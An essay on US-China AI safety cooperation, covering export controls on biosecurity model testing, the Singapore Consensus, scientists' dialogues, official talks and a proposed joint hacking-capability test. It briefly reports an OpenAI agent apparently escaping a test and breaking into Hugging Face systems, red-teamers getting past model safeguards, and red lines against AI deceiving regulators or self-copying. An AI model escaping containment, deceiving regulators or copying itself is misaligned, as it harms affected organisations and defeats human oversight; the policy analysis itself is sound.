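Controls can also obstruct safety work inside a single American company. Many of the experts who can judge whether an AI model would help someone make a biological weapon are foreign. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) argues that testing models for this danger may therefore break American export law.

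A tester might get a model to describe how to grow a dangerous virus, then write down the answer and how she got past the safeguards. If that information is secret and detailed enough, showing it to a foreign colleague may be a deemed export. The exclusion for published information doesn't help much, because companies keep such results confidential. Even a model trained entirely on public texts may combine them into something no public source contains.

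Two sets of rules apply. The Commerce Department's export regulations cover unpublished methods for producing listed pathogens and toxins. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover agents designed or modified for military use, and are much stricter. Commerce goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while the State Department counts every citizenship the person has ever held. The table shows how both sets of rules apply to three testers on American work visas.

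| Tester | Secret method for producing Nipah virus (Commerce) | Secret method for weaponising anthrax (State) |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian citizen | Usually no licence | Authorisation needed |
| Canadian citizen who used to be a Chinese citizen | Usually no licence | Authorisation needed, and normally refused because of the link to China |
| Chinese citizen | Licence needed | Authorisation needed, and normally refused |

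The Commerce Department is lenient with the Canadians because Canada belongs to the Australia Group, whose 43 members coordinate controls on chemical and biological exports. China is not a member. Bloomfield and colleagues say an authorisation from either department can take a month or more, while companies often want to finish testing within weeks. A company could delay the model, leave foreign experts out of the tests, or risk a penalty.

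American testers also worry about the Commerce Department's ban on helping anyone develop biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think an honest safety test should not count as help, but Commerce would need to confirm this before a cautious lawyer could be sure.

They do not name a test that the rules stopped, and companies regularly hire outside testers with foreign staff. Both departments can also grant authorisations that last several years, so a company that plans ahead can avoid much of the delay. However, in October 2025 OpenAI told the White House that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for a general authorisation covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests. OpenAI would benefit from lighter rules, though the authorisation would help its competitors just as much.

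Export law can encourage testing as well. A developer might be responsible for an illegal export if its public chatbot gave controlled information to a foreign user, so it has a reason to find out beforehand what the model will reveal. Bloomfield and colleagues want to keep that incentive. They propose official guidance, faster licensing, and a narrow exemption for approved organisations that screen their staff and keep records for government inspectors. They suggest the exemption might cover only people from low-risk countries. A British biologist could then join the tests without a separate licence, but a Chinese biologist probably could not.

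## Which exchanges can continue between rivals, and under what conditions?

American and Chinese researchers still meet to talk about AI safety, often in third countries, and mostly discuss work that is public or soon will be. Their governments have started talking again too. These exchanges involve little secret material, which makes them fairly safe but also limits what they can achieve.

### Singapore

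On 26 April 2025 Singapore's government brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries to agree on what AI safety researchers should work on. The result was *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). An eight-member committee that included Yoshua Bengio of Mila, Max Tegmark of MIT, and Xue Lan and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua wrote the first draft. They drew on the International AI Safety Report and on research agendas that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Britain's safety institute and others had already published. They sent the draft to all the participants, revised it several times, and aimed to keep the points on which the group broadly agreed.

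The people listed in the result contributed as individuals, not on behalf of their employers, and nobody signed it as governments sign a treaty. One contributor was Juntao Dai, lead author on the Safe RLHF paper, who was then at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The US government had added the academy to its Entity List a month earlier, but the listing did not stop Americans from discussing published research with him.

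The committee's priorities covered measuring risks, building systems that behave as intended, and keeping control of them after release, but not policy. The committee also pointed to "areas of mutual interest", such as risk thresholds, where a company or country could share results with competitors with little disadvantage to itself.

A second meeting followed in May 2026. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority ran the secretariat with Concordia AI from Beijing and the Future of Life Institute from the United States. The Singapore government presumably paid most of the costs. In the new edition, Bengio and colleagues added a fourth subject, how society can withstand AI failures and misuse, because incidents had become more common. A companion report set out ten principles for AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs.

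The list of contributors changed more than the priorities did. In 2025 it included staff of several American AI companies but nobody from the big Chinese ones. By 2026 Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei were on it, as were two people from the Chinese state research academy CAICT. The British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes took part, but nobody from their American counterpart, CAISI, is listed.

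Neither edition commits anyone to doing the research or paying for it. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. If so, the companies involved needed stronger reasons to use those methods, and a better list of research priorities would not have helped much.

Part of Singapore's appeal is practical. American and Chinese citizens can make short visits without a visa, whereas German visa officers reportedly kept many Chinese researchers away from the IJCAI conference in Bremen. Singapore is on good terms with both governments, and people there work in English. Companies can also hire from both countries, which helps explain why Microsoft and Alibaba have laboratories in the city.

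Moving to Singapore does not by itself free people from American or Chinese law. Sharing controlled American technical information with a Chinese citizen in Singapore may require the same US licence as sharing it with him in Beijing, though a Chinese researcher who has become a permanent resident of Singapore counts as Singaporean. Companies can't change their status as easily, because American chip controls also apply to the Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese companies. China can also still exert control over people who move their businesses abroad, as the founders of Manus found after moving their company to Singapore.

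### Scientists' meetings and the safety institutes

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are smaller and more outspoken than the Singapore meetings. They are run by the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit. Senior Chinese and Western scientists meet for a few days and publish a joint statement. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes two of these statements. The first, from Ditchley Park in England in 2023, called for coordinated action on AI risks. The second, from Beijing in 2024, set out red lines for AI systems, including deceiving regulators and copying themselves without human approval.

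The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia later built their risk framework around red lines. That may be the dialogues' clearest influence on a developer, though others were using the idea by then.

The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence on AI safety, much as the UN's climate panel does for global warming. It grew out of the Bletchley Park summit. Bengio chairs it, governments nominate experts to advise the writers, and Britain provides the secretariat. The report makes no policy recommendations, so governments that disagree about policy can still support it. Chinese scientists have advised on it from the start, and China backed the 2026 edition. Bengio confirmed to *TIME* that the United States declined to back it.

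China also does not belong to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, launched in November 2024 to share research and develop common ways of testing models. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, regret its exclusion. The members pay for their own institutes and sometimes test the same models to see whether they get the same results. Singapore led one such exercise in ten languages, including Mandarin. If China joined, it would have to decide which organization to send, since the China AI Safety and Development Association does not test models itself.

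The US and Chinese governments therefore tend not to attend the same meetings. Both belong to the United Nations, which held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in the summer of 2026 (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026), but a meeting of 193 countries is poorly suited to comparing test methods.

A small group of scientists partly fills the gap. Bengio, Zhang Yaqin, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Andrew Yao of Shanghai have helped lead both the dialogues and the Singapore meetings, and Bengio also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. They know one another well, which helps. But agreement among these bodies is weaker evidence of worldwide agreement than it looks, because many of the same people wrote their conclusions.

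Saad Siddiqui, a lead author of both the study of dialogue topics and the Bucknall paper on cooperation between rivals, works for the Safe AI Forum. Bengio co-wrote the Bucknall paper. Because of their roles, both have reason to want such meetings to continue, which matters when judging the research on cooperation.

### What the two governments have agreed

The first official U.S.-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Washington hoped to manage particular risks, while Beijing saw the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had done before.

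Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to try again when they met in Beijing in May 2026. On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each government alert the other to AI incidents that affect national security. The Americans kept chip controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

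Trump and Xi ended their Washington summit without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two announcements, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical. Neither passage defines an incident, names the office that would receive reports of one, or sets a deadline for reporting it.

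That summer, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during a test and broke into systems at Hugging Face. Hugging Face's chief executive told the UN Security Council that his team had tried to use closed American models for defence, but the models' safeguards got in the way, so it used an open-weight Chinese model instead (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The details above would determine whether American officials had to tell Beijing about such an incident. The victim was an American company, but an escaped agent could just as easily have reached a Chinese one.

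The next round of the dialogue was due by November. On 11 November the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted Bessent as saying that the dialogue had been launched (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026), but it is unclear whether that round took place.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the agreement's scope inconsistently, first as "any military decisions" and then as "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target in a border skirmish would break the first version but perhaps not the second. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump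 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work.

It is also unclear what either side wants from the dialogue. On the morning of the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre, complains that China has no clear public agenda either, which lets Americans propose most of the topics. Asia Society warns that leaders' approval will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless each country has agencies that can test models and act on the results.

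### Four safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to publish first and talk afterwards. Published work is outside American export control, so researchers can discuss it freely, and a rival learns from the discussion mainly how to make better use of a paper it could have read anyway. The disadvantage is delay, because a warning about a newly discovered weakness may be most useful in the weeks before anyone has written it up.

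Rivals can also agree in advance on a list of subjects. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest starting with hacking, with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and with AI errors that could cause a disaster in critical infrastructure. They would leave out export controls, China's preference for open-weight models, and Chinese access to American models. Each side would explain how it tests for these dangers and reduces them, then decide for itself what to do. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this a "parallel" approach. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants more from the talks, including limits on China's AI development and modest limits on America's.

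The United States and China probably have enough common ground to draw up a list of topics for exchange. Siddiqui and colleagues read 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents line by line and marked the risks that each discussed. They found at least moderate agreement on every major category except privacy, and strong agreement that users should know more about the systems they use. But they collected the documents in April 2024, and Trump has since revoked the Biden order that supplied much of the American material. *Can science bridge the US-China trust gap?* (Fan, 2026) reports that two scholars at China's Fudan University also favour narrow cooperation, with constant contact, clear boundaries and fewer areas of joint work.

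A list of dangerous subjects creates a problem because governments have the most to hide about those subjects. One solution is to share test methods but keep the test questions secret. A laboratory can explain how it chooses questions, how many attempts a model gets and what counts as success.

The most ambitious safeguard is a neutral computing facility, where a third country runs the test and neither rival sees the other's model or test questions. Bengio and colleagues want secure facilities for outside testers, and hardware that would let companies or states prove they are keeping a promise without revealing their secrets. Bucknall and colleagues describe a precedent from arms control, the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The country being observed could inspect the plane and its sensors before the flight, or insist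 on supplying its own plane.

American and Chinese engineers could jointly inspect the servers before either side loaded anything. Singapore would be an obvious host. But the host would have to keep out both countries' spies, and sending a closed model's weights abroad is itself an export. A company that guards its weights closely would probably refuse, at least until the facility had proved secure with less valuable models.

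### A joint test, step by step

Britain and the United States have tested models together, but American and Chinese institutes do not seem to have jointly tested any model for a dangerous ability. Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory wanted to know whether AI models can break into the computers that control a city's water supply. They could write a test procedure together, and each could then test its own country's closed models. Both could also test the same open-weight model to check that they get similar results.

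| Material | Who sees it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Written procedure | Everyone, because they publish it | Both sides must measure the same thing |
| Practice tasks, using software flaws that developers have already fixed | Both sides | An attacker gains little from them |
| Open-weight model | Both sides | Anyone can download it |
| Private tasks, using newer flaws | The side that wrote them | They could help an attacker or end up in training data |
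| Automated hacking tools | The side that built them | They may need an export licence |
| Weights of closed models | The developer | Whoever copies them has the model |
| Records of attacks by closed models | The side that ran the test | They may contain working attacks |
| Number of private tasks, attempts and successes | Both sides | The result means little without them |

The last row matters because "our model failed" could describe ten attempts or 300. If each attempt independently has a chance p of success, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Ten straight failures would still have a one in 20 chance of happening if p were as high as about 26 percent. For 300 straight failures to be that likely, p could be only about 1 percent. The two sides can exchange these numbers without revealing the tasks.

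The open-weight model provides another check. Suppose the American team gets it to complete half of the practice tasks and the Chinese team only 30 percent. The Chinese team is probably worse at drawing out a model's abilities, so its reassuring results on Chinese models deserve less trust. The Americans then have to decide whether to explain how they did better. Sharing their methods would help the Chinese laboratory recognise a dangerous model before a company released its weights, but would also help anyone who wanted to use such a model for hacking.

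Either side could also cheat, for instance by replacing hard private tasks with easy ones to make its models look harmless. To prevent that, each could give the other a digital fingerprint of its tasks beforehand, which is a short code calculated from the text that changes if even one word does. Once developers had fixed the flaws, the two sides could publish the tasks and check them against the fingerprints. But a fingerprint doesn't show that the tasks were hard enough. To check that, the two sides would need a referee they both trusted, or they would have to wait until the tasks were published.

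American law would probably allow this test if the Chinese laboratory were not on the Entity List and did no work for military intelligence. The published parts need no licence, and neither side gives the other its sensitive parts.

### Reasons for doubt

Sceptics have good evidence that statements often change little. No Chinese company that made the Seoul safety pledges had kept them by October 2025. The Trump administration proposed the incident channel in the same week Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

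China may also value the talks because they help its image. Roytburg observes that Xi's promise at the White House to keep AI under human control let Beijing look like the responsible party. Two months earlier, China had launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology. This was an apparent reference to American chip controls, and a safety dialogue could easily turn into an argument about them.

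Talks can also be used to gather information. A delegation reveals what it is working on through the questions it asks, and may reveal more than it intended in its answers. Both countries have reason to exploit this, and American intelligence analysts joined the 1990 tour of China's nuclear weapons sites. More recently, a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to its Mythos model, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. The think tank may have sincerely wanted to find security flaws in Chinese software, but the model could also have been used to find flaws in American software.

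These two objections partly offset each other, since a meeting at which officials read out prepared statements gives a spy little to collect. The risk is greater when one side sends people who know the technology and the other sends people who mostly listen, which is roughly what happened in Geneva in 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander worried in July 2026 that it might happen again, because China was rumoured to be considering a senior Communist Party leader, Cai Qi, for the first meeting. They want Washington to match his rank and also send qualified experts, but sending experts is safe only if China does the same.

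Ending the meetings would do more harm now than it would have ten years ago, because the two countries have fewer other contacts. Fan reports that the number of Chinese students in the United States fell from about 373,000 in 2019–20 to 266,000 in 2024–25. About 11,000 Americans were studying in China in 2019, and fewer than 2,000 are now. Xiao, in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, argues that treating AI as a national security matter makes cooperation harder but dialogue more urgent, especially about military AI and infrastructure. If Washington and Beijing use the incident channel to report a real failure, or their laboratories compare results on one open-weight model, sceptics will be able to judge the dialogue by more than statements.
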